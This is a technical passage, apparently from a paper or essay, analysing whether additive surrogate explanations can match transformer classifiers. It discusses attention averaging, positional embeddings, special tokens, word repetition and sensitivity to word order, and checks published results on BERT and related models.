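However, proportions are often enough to get the class right. A sum of word weights and their average always have the same sign, so if the offset is zero, a classifier that averages can put every text in the same class as an additive model, even though its log-odds are the wrong size. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves the much stronger result that transformers can check any yes-or-no property defined by a combination of polynomial inequalities in the token counts. This does not conflict with Proposition 4.1, which concerns the exact value of the log-odds.

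### Positional embeddings and the capacity argument

In BERT and GPT-2, a "perfect" in slot 1 and a "perfect" in slot 2 start from different vectors, so step 1 of the proof fails. The average of the first n positional vectors generally changes with n, so the head's output can carry information about length. Yehudai and colleagues note that marking only the last slot with a positional embedding is enough to avoid the duplication problem.

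Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that positional embeddings could in theory let a transformer tell lengths apart. Their reply is that the feed-forward block would then have to undo the softmax for every possible text. With 30,000 tokens and 1,024 slots there are 30,000¹⁰²⁴ texts, or about 10⁴⁵⁸⁵. They set this against a bound from learning theory on how many input-output pairs a two-layer network can represent:

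number of pairs ≤ constant × d·h · log(d·h)

Here d is the length of a token's vector (768 for BERT, though the paper prints 786), and h is the number of hidden units in the feed-forward block (3,072). The product on the right is about 35 million before the constant. Leemann and colleagues conclude that the inversion is impossible in realistic networks and that one can neglect positional embeddings.

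This conclusion does not follow. The bound applies to arbitrary outputs, where knowing the right answer for some texts doesn't help with the others. The outputs of a sum are related, because every text uses the same token weights. A bag-of-tokens model therefore needs only 30,000 weights and an offset to return the right value on all 10⁴⁵⁸⁵ texts.

The capacity argument would also rule out networks that have been shown to learn sums. In Leemann and colleagues' own experiment, a two-layer fully connected network with 400 hidden units recovers the true word weights of their synthetic data. Yet a ten-word vocabulary allows about 850 million different texts of up to 30 words, even ignoring word order, which is far more than the same bound would permit for a network of that size.

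The later layers would have a simpler task. If the attention scores are equal, the head outputs the sum of the word weights divided by the input length n. Recovering the sum takes only this average and n, however large the vocabulary is. The network has to convert its signal for length into n and multiply the average by it. Multiplication reduces to squaring, since ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²]/4, and hidden units can approximate a square with short line segments.

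Yehudai and colleagues study the harder half of this task, turning 1/n into n. Their construction uses four hidden units for every possible count, or 4,096 for counts up to 1,024. They also claim that the number of units must grow in proportion to the largest count, but the proof relies on an inequality that fails for every count above 3. (For a count of 100, it requires 99 to be no more than 98.02.) A direct calculation shows that far fewer units are enough. The curve y = 1/x can be approximated by straight lines that meet half a unit below it at x = 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/1,024. This takes 31 lines, with one hidden unit for each bend between them, and keeps every recovered count within half a unit of the true one. About 100 lines would reduce the error to a twentieth of a unit. BERT has 3,072 hidden units in each block, which is more than enough for either version.

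The main theorems of Yehudai and colleagues concern a different difficulty, keeping a separate count for every token. An additive classifier doesn't need separate counts, only the total of the weights, which a head can carry in a single dimension of its value vectors. Separate counts are easy to keep when the token vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. When the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the dimension, simply adding up the vectors leads to errors that can grow with the square root of the input length. BERT is in this second range, with 30,000 tokens and 768 dimensions.

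*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) examines a lemma by Hahn (2020) that provides a better general argument against addition. For any given transformer encoder that meets the lemma's conditions, changing one token changes the output by at most a constant divided by the text's length. In an additive classifier, replacing "perfect" with "worst" changes the output by the same amount in a text of 10 words as in one of 10,000. So no single transformer that the lemma covers can be additive on texts of unlimited length, even with positional embeddings. But the lemma only weakly constrains a classifier with a maximum length, because the constant may be large. It also requires functions whose output cannot jump when the input barely changes, and layer normalization as originally defined does not meet this condition.

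Training may not find weights that add, even when such weights exist. Chiang and Cholak construct a transformer that decides whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and it makes no mistakes on strings of 1 to 1,000 symbols. But they could not train a transformer to do the same. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), a standard one-layer encoder failed to learn to count in parallel. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count tokens in sequences of 50 and found that the error rose sharply as soon as they tested longer sequences.

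These results make it less likely that an ordinary classifier has learned to undo the division. This evidence is indirect, however, because an odd-or-even decision is wrong as soon as the count is off by one, while a slightly wrong log-odds may do no harm. Leemann and colleagues also point to experiments on unmodified models, whose outputs barely changed as a word was repeated.

### A fixed special token preserves the count

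Leemann and colleagues treat CLS as an ordinary token in their analysis, but in the BERT experiments they prepend it to every text, as the architecture requires. The network then receives CLS followed by k copies of "perfect", so its input tokens are no longer all identical. The proof does not cover this case, even without positional embeddings. This exception does not apply to GPT-2 when it is used without a beginning-of-sequence token.

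Suppose CLS and the k copies all have the same raw score. Each of the k + 1 tokens gets a weight of 1/(k + 1), so the copies together get k/(k + 1).

| Copies of the word | Combined weight of the copies | Weight of CLS | Gain from the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 29 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
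| 30 | 0.968 | 0.032 | 0.001 |

If the word and CLS have different value vectors, the head's output changes with every added copy of the word, so averaging preserves the count. Chiang and Cholak's construction relies on this. Its first layer gives all tokens equal weight and stores two numbers, the share of tokens that are ones and the share that are CLS. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of ones.

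The information survives, but it becomes harder to use as the number of copies grows. To produce a sum, later layers have to invert the curve in the table. If x is the combined attention weight of k copies, the count is x/(1 − x), and the slope of this function is (k + 1)². For one copy the slope is 4, so an error of 0.001 in x shifts the recovered count by only 0.004. For 30 copies the slope is 961, and the same error shifts the count by almost a whole copy. If each copy should add 1.5 to the log-odds, the resulting error in the log-odds is about 1.4.

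The scores need not be equal, however, and a suitable choice makes the inversion almost unnecessary. Let CLS have the weight of c ordinary tokens, which takes a raw score that is higher by log c. Give CLS a value of 0 and every other token a value of c · w(t). For a text of n words the head then returns

c · [ w(t₁) + … + w(tₙ) ] / (c + n) = [ w(t₁) + … + w(tₙ) ] / (1 + n/c)

With c = 1,000, the raw score of CLS has to be only 6.9 higher than the others, and the result for 30 words is 0.97 times the true sum. For any fixed maximum length, a large enough c brings the result arbitrarily close to the true sum. An attention head with a fixed special token can therefore approximate addition without the later layers. Proposition 4.1 does not extend to this approximation.

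This requires CLS to take nearly all the attention and the values of the other tokens to be very large, so training may never reach such weights. For a fixed c, the effect of a single word still shrinks as the text grows far beyond c tokens, consistent with Hahn's lemma.

Trained transformers make some use of special tokens in this way. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the next token in random sequences where each token depends only on the few before it. They prove that a beginning-of-sequence token can add a constant to the denominator of the attention average, alongside the counts of the other tokens, as c does above. When the best prediction required such a constant, models with the token matched that prediction. The task called for a smoothed proportion rather than a sum, so the experiment shows that training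 can adjust a special token's weight in the attention average, but not that it leads classifiers to add.

### Exact equality and close fits

The proposition concerns exact equality on texts of every length up to C, and its proof reaches a contradiction by comparing two texts of different lengths. No contradiction arises if every text has the same length n. A head with equal raw scores and values of n · w(t) then returns the bag-of-tokens sum exactly, because averaging divides by n and cancels the factor of n in the values. Yehudai and colleagues use the same trick to get exact token counts at a known length.

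Masked copies of one text all have the same length, so the proposition sets no limit on the R² of an additive surrogate under masking. If even the best additive surrogate for a classifier has a low R² under masking, the cause is something that classifier has learned, such as unequal attention or interactions in later layers, rather than a property all transformers must share.

When lengths vary, the gap between an average and a sum may still be small. The synthetic data of Leemann and colleagues offer a convenient example, because the word weights average to zero once one takes into account how often each word occurs. Let σ² be the variance of a single word's weight. For independent words, the sum then has variance σ² · E[n], the average has variance σ² · E[1/n], and their covariance is σ². The squared correlation between the sum and the average is therefore

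R² = 1 / ( E[n] · E[1/n] )

The lengths follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 15 and a maximum of 30, for which this comes to 0.96. A head that has no information about length and multiplies its average by about 14.5 would therefore account for 96% of the variance of the true sum. Conversely, if a classifier only averaged, an additive surrogate could account for at least 96% of the variance of its outputs on these texts.

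The same rescaled average fails badly on the texts the proof uses. It gives about 21.7 for any number of copies of "perfect", while the true sum for two copies is 3.0. But "perfect perfect" would appear about once in a billion texts from this distribution, so the error hardly affects the overall fit. Leemann and colleagues write that additive explanations "cannot possess high fidelity" for transformers, but their proposition makes the much weaker claim that fidelity cannot be perfect over all texts.

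The 96% figure depends on the narrow range of lengths. If half the texts had 50 words and half had 450, the formula would give an R² of only 0.36, because the same average would correspond to a sum nine times as large in the longer texts. Averaging is therefore a greater problem for a global surrogate for reviews of very different lengths than for a surrogate for these short synthetic texts.

A local surrogate for a long review is in a better position. Suppose again that a classifier takes a plain average A of its word values, and that someone deletes r of the n words, whose values are v₁ to vᵣ. The output changes by

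(r · A − v₁ − … − vᵣ) / (n − r)

Summing the effects of deleting each of the r words on its own gives the same expression with n − 1 in place of n − r. For ten deletions from a 200-word review, the divisor is 199 in the sum and 190 in the actual change, so the sum would predict a change about 5% smaller than the actual one.

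## What happens when a word is repeated

The proof in the previous section implies that a transformer without positional embeddings or fixed special tokens gives "perfect" the same log-odds however many times the word appears. BERT and GPT-2 have positional embeddings, so the proof doesn't cover them. Leemann and colleagues tested whether they behave the same way, using artificial texts with known log-odds.

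### Ten words with known weights

Their vocabulary has ten words, each with a fixed weight and a fixed chance of filling any given slot.

| Words | Weight | Chance of filling a slot (each word) |
|---|---|---|
| the, we, movie, watch | 0 | 1/6 |
| good | 0.6 | 1/15 |
| ok | −0.6 | 1/15 |
| best | 1.0 | 1/20 |
| bad | −1.0 | 1/20 |
| perfect | 1.5 | 1/20 |
| worst | −1.5 | 1/20 |

Each text's length is drawn from a binomial distribution with a mean of 15 and a maximum of 30. Its slots are filled independently, and the sum of the weights is the text's true log-odds. The label is then drawn at random with the corresponding probability, so a text with log-odds of 1.5 gets the positive label about 82% of the time. The networks are trained on the texts and labels, without access to the weights, for five epochs of 5,000 texts each, in batches of 20.

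Leemann and colleagues then gave the trained networks texts containing only the word "perfect", repeated an increasing number of times, with CLS in front for the BERT models. The true log-odds rise by 1.5 with every copy. Two-layer fully connected networks reproduced this increase with some estimation error. BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT (a smaller network trained to imitate BERT) returned almost the same value for any number of copies, and adding layers did not change this.

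### Shapley values on the same texts

Leemann and colleagues also used Kernel SHAP to compute Shapley values for the repeated texts. Each "perfect" should get 1.5 regardless of the text's length. The values for a fully connected network with 400 hidden units came close to this, but for BERT and GPT-2 the values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

This pattern follows directly from the flat outputs. Suppose a classifier gives log-odds of c to any number of copies and 0 to the empty text. When the copies enter one at a time, the first raises the score by c and the rest add nothing. Each copy is equally likely to come first, so in a text of n copies

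Shapley value of each copy = c/n

In the four-layer BERT from the additivity test, a single "perfect" scores c = 2.5. The estimated weight, c/n, is therefore 2.5 for one copy, 1.25 for two and 0.25 for ten. It falls below the true weight of 1.5 once n exceeds c/1.5, so a model with a higher plateau overestimates the weight up to a larger number of copies.

The SHAP result therefore reflects the same flat curve and adds no independent evidence. The Shapley values correctly divide up the classifier's output. An explanation that gave every copy 1.5 would match the data but misdescribe BERT, because the classifier had already failed to recover that value before anyone fitted a surrogate.

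### Fitting the BERT scores step by step

The additivity test already showed that no additive model matches the four-layer BERT's scores. Leemann and colleagues reach the same conclusion by fitting a position-aware additive surrogate to BERT's rounded scores, one text at a time.

| Text | BERT's log-odds | Weight that the surrogate needs |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | w₁(perfect) = 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | w₂(perfect) = 0 |
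| worst | −2.6 | w₁(worst) = −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | w₂(worst) = 0.1 |

These four texts determine every weight. A second copy never changed the score by more than 0.1, so the surrogate gives the second slot almost no influence. It predicts 2.5 + 0.1 = 2.6 for "perfect worst" and −2.6 + 0 = −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT's score for the mixed text is 0.0, so the error is 2.6 whichever order BERT scored. Adding an offset for each text length would not change this, as in the additivity test.

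A second word changes the output a lot when it differs from the first, but hardly at all when it repeats it. An average behaves the same way. The average of 2.5 and 2.5 is still 2.5, while the average of 2.5 and −2.6 is −0.05.

However, a classifier that adds up word scores and caps the total would behave the same way. Suppose it adds 3 for every "perfect", subtracts 3 for every "worst", and keeps the total between −2.5 and 2.5. Its scores for the five texts would be 2.5, 2.5, −2.5, −2.5 and 0, all within 0.1 of BERT's. BERT's scores must have some limit, because layer normalization limits the size of the vector that reaches the classification head. A limit as low as 2.5 is less plausible for a well-trained classifier, since nearly 30% of the training texts have true log-odds above 2.5 or below −2.5.

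A plain average also produces log-odds that are too small for ordinary texts. If "perfect" had a value of 2.5, the other words had values in proportion to their weights, and all words got equal attention, the log-odds of ordinary texts would typically lie within about 0.3 of zero, whereas the true log-odds have a standard deviation of 2.4. A BERT that had learned log-odds of roughly the right size would have to give neutral words much less attention or amplify the average in later layers.

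The text "perfect perfect worst" would help decide between the two accounts. The sum with a ceiling gives it 2.5, while the average gives it (2.5 + 2.5 − 2.6)/3 = 0.8. Both accounts rule out an additive surrogate for texts like these, but they differ on what a better surrogate should look like.

### Texts unlike the training data

The flat curves may have nothing to do with attention and may instead arise because the training texts probably never contained "perfect" five times in a row. The word fills one slot in twenty, so the probability that five given slots in a row all contain it is (1/20)⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Even if all 25,000 training texts were different, the chance that any of them contained such a run is only about 8%. As with heavily masked texts, the outputs may therefore reveal little about what the classifier learned.

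Texts that only repeat "perfect" are unusual mainly because they contain no other words. About one training text in 1,200 has five or more copies of "perfect" scattered among other words, or around 20 texts in the whole training run. But the average weight per word in ordinary texts has a standard deviation of 0.16, and in a text of nothing but "perfect" the average is 1.5, more than nine standard deviations from the mean. With several copies, the sum is also outside the usual range. Five copies have true log-odds of 7.5, about three standard deviations above the mean. Log-odds this high are also hard to estimate from labels, because a text at 7.5 gets the negative label only about once in 1,800 draws.

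The results for the fully connected networks partly rebut this objection. These networks were trained on the same kind of texts and labels and still followed the rising line, so the training data contain enough information to find the weights. The flat curves must therefore come from some difference between the networks.

That difference may not come from the softmax in the attention heads. A network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged) is piecewise linear, so it continues in a straight line far outside its training range. The true relation is also a straight line if the network's inputs are word counts, or one indicator for each pair of word and slot. Leemann and colleagues do not say how they encoded the texts for these networks, but either encoding would make the control unusually well suited to extrapolating a sum. Its success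 shows that one kind of network extrapolates correctly, but not that transformers cannot learn to add on the texts they were trained on.

A better test would stay inside the training range by taking ordinary ten-word texts and writing each one twice. About 96% of the training texts have between 10 and 20 words, so both versions would have a normal length and mix of words. Doubling a text doubles a sum over its words and leaves an average unchanged. If BERT's log-odds doubled on these texts but stayed flat on "perfect perfect perfect", extrapolation would be the better explanation of the flat curve.

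If the training set included many texts of a single repeated word, at every length, and BERT's curve still stayed flat, unfamiliar inputs could not be the reason. To test whether the softmax is responsible, one could also train the same transformer with attention heads that add the value vectors without normalizing the weights. If only that version followed the rising line, the normalization would be the likely cause.

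### Repetition among other words

Real reviews rarely consist of one repeated word. More often a reviewer writes "perfect" three or four times among many other words, and then even a classifier that averages responds to each copy. Suppose the text has m other words and k copies of "perfect", and a copy gets r times as much attention as one of the other words. The copies' combined share of the attention average is

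share = rk / (rk + m)

and the output moves from the average value of the other words towards the value of "perfect" in proportion to this share. For ten other words, the share grows as follows.

| Copies of "perfect" | Share with equal attention (r = 1) | Share with ten times the attention (r = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

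If every word gets equal attention, the second copy adds almost as much as the first, and a sum would fit the first few copies fairly well. If the repeated word gets ten times the attention of each other word, the first copy already takes half the average and the second adds only a third as much. In a 200-word review with equal attention, five copies have 4.9 times the share of one copy, so the levelling-off would barely affect an additive surrogate's fit. Repetition is therefore a serious problem for additive surrogates when the repeated word takes up much of a short text or attracts most of the attention.

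Most of the evidence on repetition in larger transformers comes from language models, which predict the next word rather than a class. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses inputs made of a question, a block of text repeated N times, and a fixed ending. It proves that the model's final vector at the ending converges to a limit as N grows. In the first layer, each head's output is a ratio of two averages over the input, and both averages converge as the repeated block comes to make up nearly all of the input. The proof then extends this convergence through the remaining layers.

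The theorem covers models that mask later tokens and encode only the relative distance between tokens, so it does not apply to BERT or GPT-2. For the models it covers, the result would also hold if a continuous classification head replaced the word predictor, because the head would receive the same converging vector. The output of an additive surrogate that gives the repeated block a nonzero weight would move further from the classifier's output with every repetition.

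The limit may lie far beyond the length of any real text, so measurements matter too. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result: if positional information fades with distance, the final vectors for n and n + 1 copies of a last token become arbitrarily close as n grows. The paper also measures this gap in Gemma 7B, a Google language model. When a string of ones was around 50 digits long, adding another "1" changed the final vector by an amount close to the limit of the model's numerical precision. The gap shrank more slowly with varied digits, and in a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the output of LLaMA-2's first attention layer for a single token with its output for a prefix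 followed by 500 copies of that token. It links the model's inability to tell the two apart to its strange behaviour on repeated words.

A network can still hold the count internally when its output is flat. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested five Llama and Qwen models on counting repeated words. Given ten copies of "apple", the smallest Llama output 8. But a linear regression on the model's internal vectors predicted the true number with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer onwards, and the wrong answer first appeared in a feed-forward block near the end of the network. The regression used only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 copies, and more copies always meant a longer prompt, so it may have picked up the prompt's length rather than a count of the word. Either the length or the count would be enough to convert an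 average back into a sum.

Running the same regression on the BERT classifiers of Leemann and colleagues would help show whether flat log-odds come from the architecture or the training. If the number of copies could be read from the classifiers' internal vectors while the log-odds stayed flat, the averaging in the attention heads would not have destroyed the information. The later layers would not have learned to use it, and more varied training might change the result. If the number could not be read from the vectors, the case for an architectural cause would be stronger.

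### When more copies lower the score

In an average or a sum with a ceiling, an extra copy of a word never pushes the output back towards where it was before the first copy. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, reports that extra copies can have this effect in language models. The experiment puts 1 to 30 copies of a noun at the start of a text and measures the probability that the model predicts the same noun at a later slot. When the slot comes directly after the copies, the probability rises and levels off by about 20 copies in the three models tested. When a new clause such as "The word I keep thinking about is" comes in between, the probability typically peaks early and then declines. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the mean probability falls from 0.223 at 3 copies to 0.065 at 30.

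Wang's main statistic overstates how uniform the decline is. For each noun, it measures the drop from the highest probability at any number of copies to the probability at 30, as a fraction of the highest. The average is positive for all 13 models, but the statistic can never be negative, because the highest probability is chosen from a range that includes 30 copies. A few nouns that peak before 30 copies are therefore enough to make the average positive. The mean curves are better evidence, and they decline before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. In a second experiment with four other languages, 30 of 42 combinations of model, language and sentence show the same decline.

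Wang also measured how much of the later slot's attention goes to the copies. If every copy kept the same raw score, the ratio of the copies' share to the rest would grow tenfold between 3 and 30 copies. From Wang's rounded figures, it grows about 10-fold in OLMo-2-7B, 7-fold in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 6-fold in Qwen2.5-7B, which is roughly what averaging would produce. It grows less than twofold in ModernBERT-large, the only one of the four models without a causal mask and so the closest to BERT. These measurements cover ten nouns per model. They don't explain the decline, because in the three causal models the copies' share of attention rises while the noun's probability eventually falls.

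These results concern word prediction rather than classification. A noun that has just appeared 30 times may be a less likely next word, although Wang found similar declines after clauses that call for the repeated word. There is no comparable reason for a sentiment classifier's output to become less positive at the thirtieth "perfect". If it did, neither an additive surrogate nor one that averaged fixed word values would reproduce the decline.

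## Word order and position-specific weights

A bag-of-tokens surrogate scores a text using only its token counts, so it gives every ordering of the text the same score. If the classifier's log-odds change with the order, no choice of surrogate weights can reproduce that change.

### The smallest possible error

Suppose a classifier gives "good, not bad" log-odds of 2 and "bad, not good" log-odds of −2. The surrogate has to predict the same number for both. The best choice is the mean, 0, which is off by 2 on each text, so the MSE is at least 4.

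The same reasoning works for any test set. Put texts in the same group if they contain the same tokens the same number of times. The surrogate's prediction is constant within a group, and the constant with the lowest squared error is the group's mean. Therefore

MSE ≥ E [ Var( F(t) | tokens of t ) ]

where F(t) is the classifier's log-odds, Var is their variance over the orderings in one group, and E averages over the groups in proportion to their size. Dividing this floor by the total variance of F and subtracting the result from 1 gives the highest R² that a bag-of-tokens surrogate could reach. For a test set of random shuffles, two classifier runs per text are enough to estimate the floor. One shuffles each text twice and takes half the mean squared difference between the two scores.

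The floor depends on which orderings the test set contains. Two ordinary film reviews almost never consist of exactly the same words, so on unaltered reviews every group has one member and the floor is 0. Deletion and masking keep the remaining words in their original order, so they also rarely produce two orderings of the same words. A surrogate can therefore do well on the usual fidelity tests even if the classifier depends heavily on word order. Leemann and colleagues, however, draw each word of their synthetic texts independently, so every ordering of a text is equally likely and any sensitivity to order contributes fully to the floor.

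A classifier can have a floor of 0 without being additive. For example, one that returns the highest word score in the text ignores word order, but no sum can match it.

### How often the label survives shuffling

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed figures by task in *Out of Order*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (another variant of BERT) separately on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks. For each network, they kept only examples that it classified correctly, with equal numbers from both classes, and then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy is therefore 100% before shuffling, and guessing would give 50%. The figures below are averages over the three networks and ten random shuffles.

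| Task | Question for the classifier | Correct after shuffling | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| RTE | Does one text imply the other? | 75.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| SST-2 | Is a film-review sentence positive? | 84.0% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
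| QNLI | Does the text answer the question? | 89.4% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

On CoLA, the classifiers labelled most shuffled sentences ungrammatical, which is sensible for a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Those labels matched the originals for about half the examples, which is why the result looks like guessing. In the other tasks, at least three quarters of the labels stayed the same after shuffling.

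For sentiment, much of the damage comes from separating neighbouring words. Accuracy on SST-2 was 90.6% when Pham and colleagues shuffled blocks of three words instead of single words, and 97.8% when they only swapped two nouns. They also used LIME to find the most important word in each sentence that RoBERTa still labelled correctly after each of five shuffles. When a sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. A classifier can label such sentences from one strong word, which shuffling doesn't remove.

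Classifiers are more sensitive to word order in natural language inference, where they decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) reordered both sentences of each pair 100 times so that no word kept its place. On pairs that the large version of RoBERTa had classified correctly, it gave the correct label to an average of 70.7% of the reorderings, whereas a classifier that ignored order would score 100%. The paper's best-known figure, that 98.7% of pairs have at least one reordering with the correct label, is much weaker evidence of insensitivity, because with three classes even random labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

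Training can change these results greatly with little effect on accuracy on normal sentences. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible on shuffled sentences. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled reordering fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal sentences stayed at about 91%. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect swapped words, then fine-tuned it on SST-2. Its accuracy on shuffled sentences was 77.0%, compared with 84.3% for ordinary RoBERTa, although the two did almost equally well on normal sentences. The floor on a bag-of-tokens surrogate's error can therefore differ greatly between classifiers with the same test accuracy, so it has to be measured for each one.

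Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, shuffled both the training and test texts, so their results show how much a task needs word order rather than how an ordinary classifier responds when the order changes. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 86.7%, though part of that drop may come from removing punctuation before shuffling. A simpler bag-of-words model based on pretrained word vectors reached only 80.0%. The advantage of BERT on shuffled text over this model cannot come from word order, so it must come from better word representations, the way BERT combines words, or both. If the way it combines words matters, an additive surrogate could have a large error even for a classifier that learned nothing about order.

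GLUE may also understate the importance of order. *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* (2022) reports that various language tasks outside GLUE require it. Studies of newer and larger models mostly concern generated answers instead of class scores, and their results vary with what the experimenters shuffle. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that reordering parts of the input, such as the options of a multiple-choice question, almost always lowers accuracy, and that longer inputs are more vulnerable. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), language models had to extract the answer to a competition mathematics problem from a written chain of reasoning. Accuracy was still between 62% and 90% when the words of the chain were randomly shuffled. Shuffling the tokens, which breaks words into scattered pieces, reduced it to 1.3% for one model and 3.3% for another.

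A bag-of-tokens surrogate gives a text the same score after its words or its tokens are shuffled. The surrogate's smallest possible error is probably much larger on texts with shuffled tokens than on texts with shuffled words, so anyone reporting that error should specify which were shuffled.

### When the label survives but the log-odds do not

The predicted label depends only on whether the log-odds are above or below zero. If shuffling a review's tokens lowers its log-odds from 5 to 1, the label stays the same. But a bag-of-tokens surrogate gives both versions the same score, so its error must be at least 2 on one of them.

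Mean confidence hides such changes because probabilities flatten out near 1. On SST-2, confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96, but in log-odds it fell from 4.6 to 3.2. These confidences must refer to the class the classifier predicts, whether right or wrong. If they referred to the correct class, the 16% of shuffled sentences that the classifier mislabels would keep the mean below 0.93.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the minimum error for a surrogate that gives both versions of a sentence the same score. Suppose every original sentence has log-odds of 4.6 towards its correct class, and every shuffled one has log-odds of 3.2 towards the predicted class. If the label stays the same, the two scores are 1.4 apart, and the best single prediction is off by 0.7 for each. If the label flips, they are 7.8 apart, and it is off by 3.9 for each. The smallest possible MSE over all sentences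 in both versions is then about 2.8. Flipped labels account for about 85% of it, although they affect only one sentence in six.

The scores in this calculation differ a lot between the two classes, so R² can still reach about 0.82 (assuming equally many flips in each direction). A bag-of-tokens surrogate could therefore reproduce most of the variation in the outputs and still have a typical error of 1.7 log-odds. The true minimum error may be higher, because log-odds of 5 and 9 both correspond to a confidence of at least 0.99, and how far individual sentences' scores moved cannot be determined from an average confidence.

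Two other results from Pham and colleagues are weaker evidence for a bag-of-tokens surrogate than they seem. One concerns STS-B, a GLUE task in which the network rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Shuffling one sentence lowered the rank correlation with human ratings only from 89.7 to 87.8 (where 100 is perfect), and the overall distribution of ratings hardly changed. But neither measure compares the same pair's ratings before and after shuffling. Shifting every rating by the same amount, for example, would not affect the correlation.

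Pham and colleagues also compared LIME weights before and after shuffling. In four of six tasks, shuffling changed the mean absolute weight per word by only about 0.008, and they conclude that each word's contribution is almost unchanged. But the mean can stay the same even when individual words' weights change. They also computed the weights only for examples whose labels stayed the same in all five shuffles, which excludes the examples where order mattered most.

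Changes in a network's internal representations also do not show how much word order affects its output. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between BERT's representations of the original and the reordered text, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.89 after shuffling blocks of eight words and 0.72 after shuffling single words. But with two classes and a linear classification head, the log-odds depend on only one direction in the final vector, so a large change in the vector can leave them unchanged, and a small change along that direction can reverse the label.

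### What position-specific weights add

The position-aware additive surrogate can give two orderings different scores, because its weights depend on the slot. Ignoring the comma, "good, not bad" has "good" in slot 1 and "bad" in slot 3, and "bad, not good" has them the other way round. Write Dᵢ for the effect of replacing "bad" with "good" in slot i:

Dᵢ = wᵢ(good) − wᵢ(bad)

The surrogate's scores for the two texts then differ by D₁ − D₃. To match log-odds of 2 and −2, this difference must be 4, as it is when D₁ = 5 and D₃ = 1. The surrogate thus separates the two texts by weighting the choice between "good" and "bad" more heavily in the first slot than in the third.

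The word "not" contributes nothing to that difference, so the surrogate must also score "good then bad" 4 higher than "bad then good", although a film that starts badly and ends well may deserve the higher score. The classifier has learned that "not" changes the effect of the word after it. This is an interaction, which the surrogate can only imitate by giving early words more weight.

A toy classifier can show how far this imitation goes. It scores "good" as 1 and "bad" as −1, reverses the sign of any word directly after "not", and adds the results. The table gives its scores for all six orderings of "good", "bad" and "not", alongside those from the closest position-aware fit.

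| Text | Toy classifier | Bag-of-tokens surrogate | Position-aware surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| good not bad | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| not bad good | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| bad good not | 0 | 0 | −1.33 |
| good bad not | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| not good bad | −2 | 0 | −0.67 |
| bad not good | −2 | 0 | −0.67 |

On these texts, the bag-of-tokens surrogate has an R² of 0 and the position-aware surrogate has an R² of 1/3. But the position-aware surrogate has an error of 1.33 on every text, including two orderings that the bag-of-tokens surrogate predicts exactly.

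No better weights exist. In the first three rows, each word appears once in each slot, and the same is true of the last three, so any position-aware sum must give both sets of rows the same total. The toy classifier's totals are 4 and −4. The same comparison can test any real classifier for additivity over reorderings, using three words or phrases of equal token length and keeping the surrounding text fixed.

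As texts get longer, position-specific weights can represent a smaller share of the ways a classifier's score could depend on word order. A text of n different words has n! orderings, but the weights can set the scores of only (n − 1)² + 1 of them independently. That is 5 out of 6 for three words, and 82 out of more than 3.6 million for ten.

### Absolute slots and relative order

Adding "overall" to the front of "good, not bad" moves every word one slot to the right. The original words keep their order, but the surrogate now uses a different set of weights. The difference between the two phrases becomes D₂ − D₄, and the first fit does not ensure that it is still 4.

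For the weights to give the right difference wherever the phrase starts, D₁ − D₃ must equal 4, D₃ − D₅ must equal 4, and so on, so Dᵢ must fall by 4 every two slots. If D₁ is 5, then D₃ is 1 and D₅ is −3, and replacing "bad" with "good" in any odd slot from slot 5 onwards would lower the score. The weights can therefore represent the order of two words at every position only if they give absurd results for single words later in the text.

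Transformers do not have this restriction, because attention compares tokens with one another and can respond to their order. Causal models with several layers can do this even without positional embeddings. Irie recalls experiments in which such language models performed well with 12, 24 and 42 layers.

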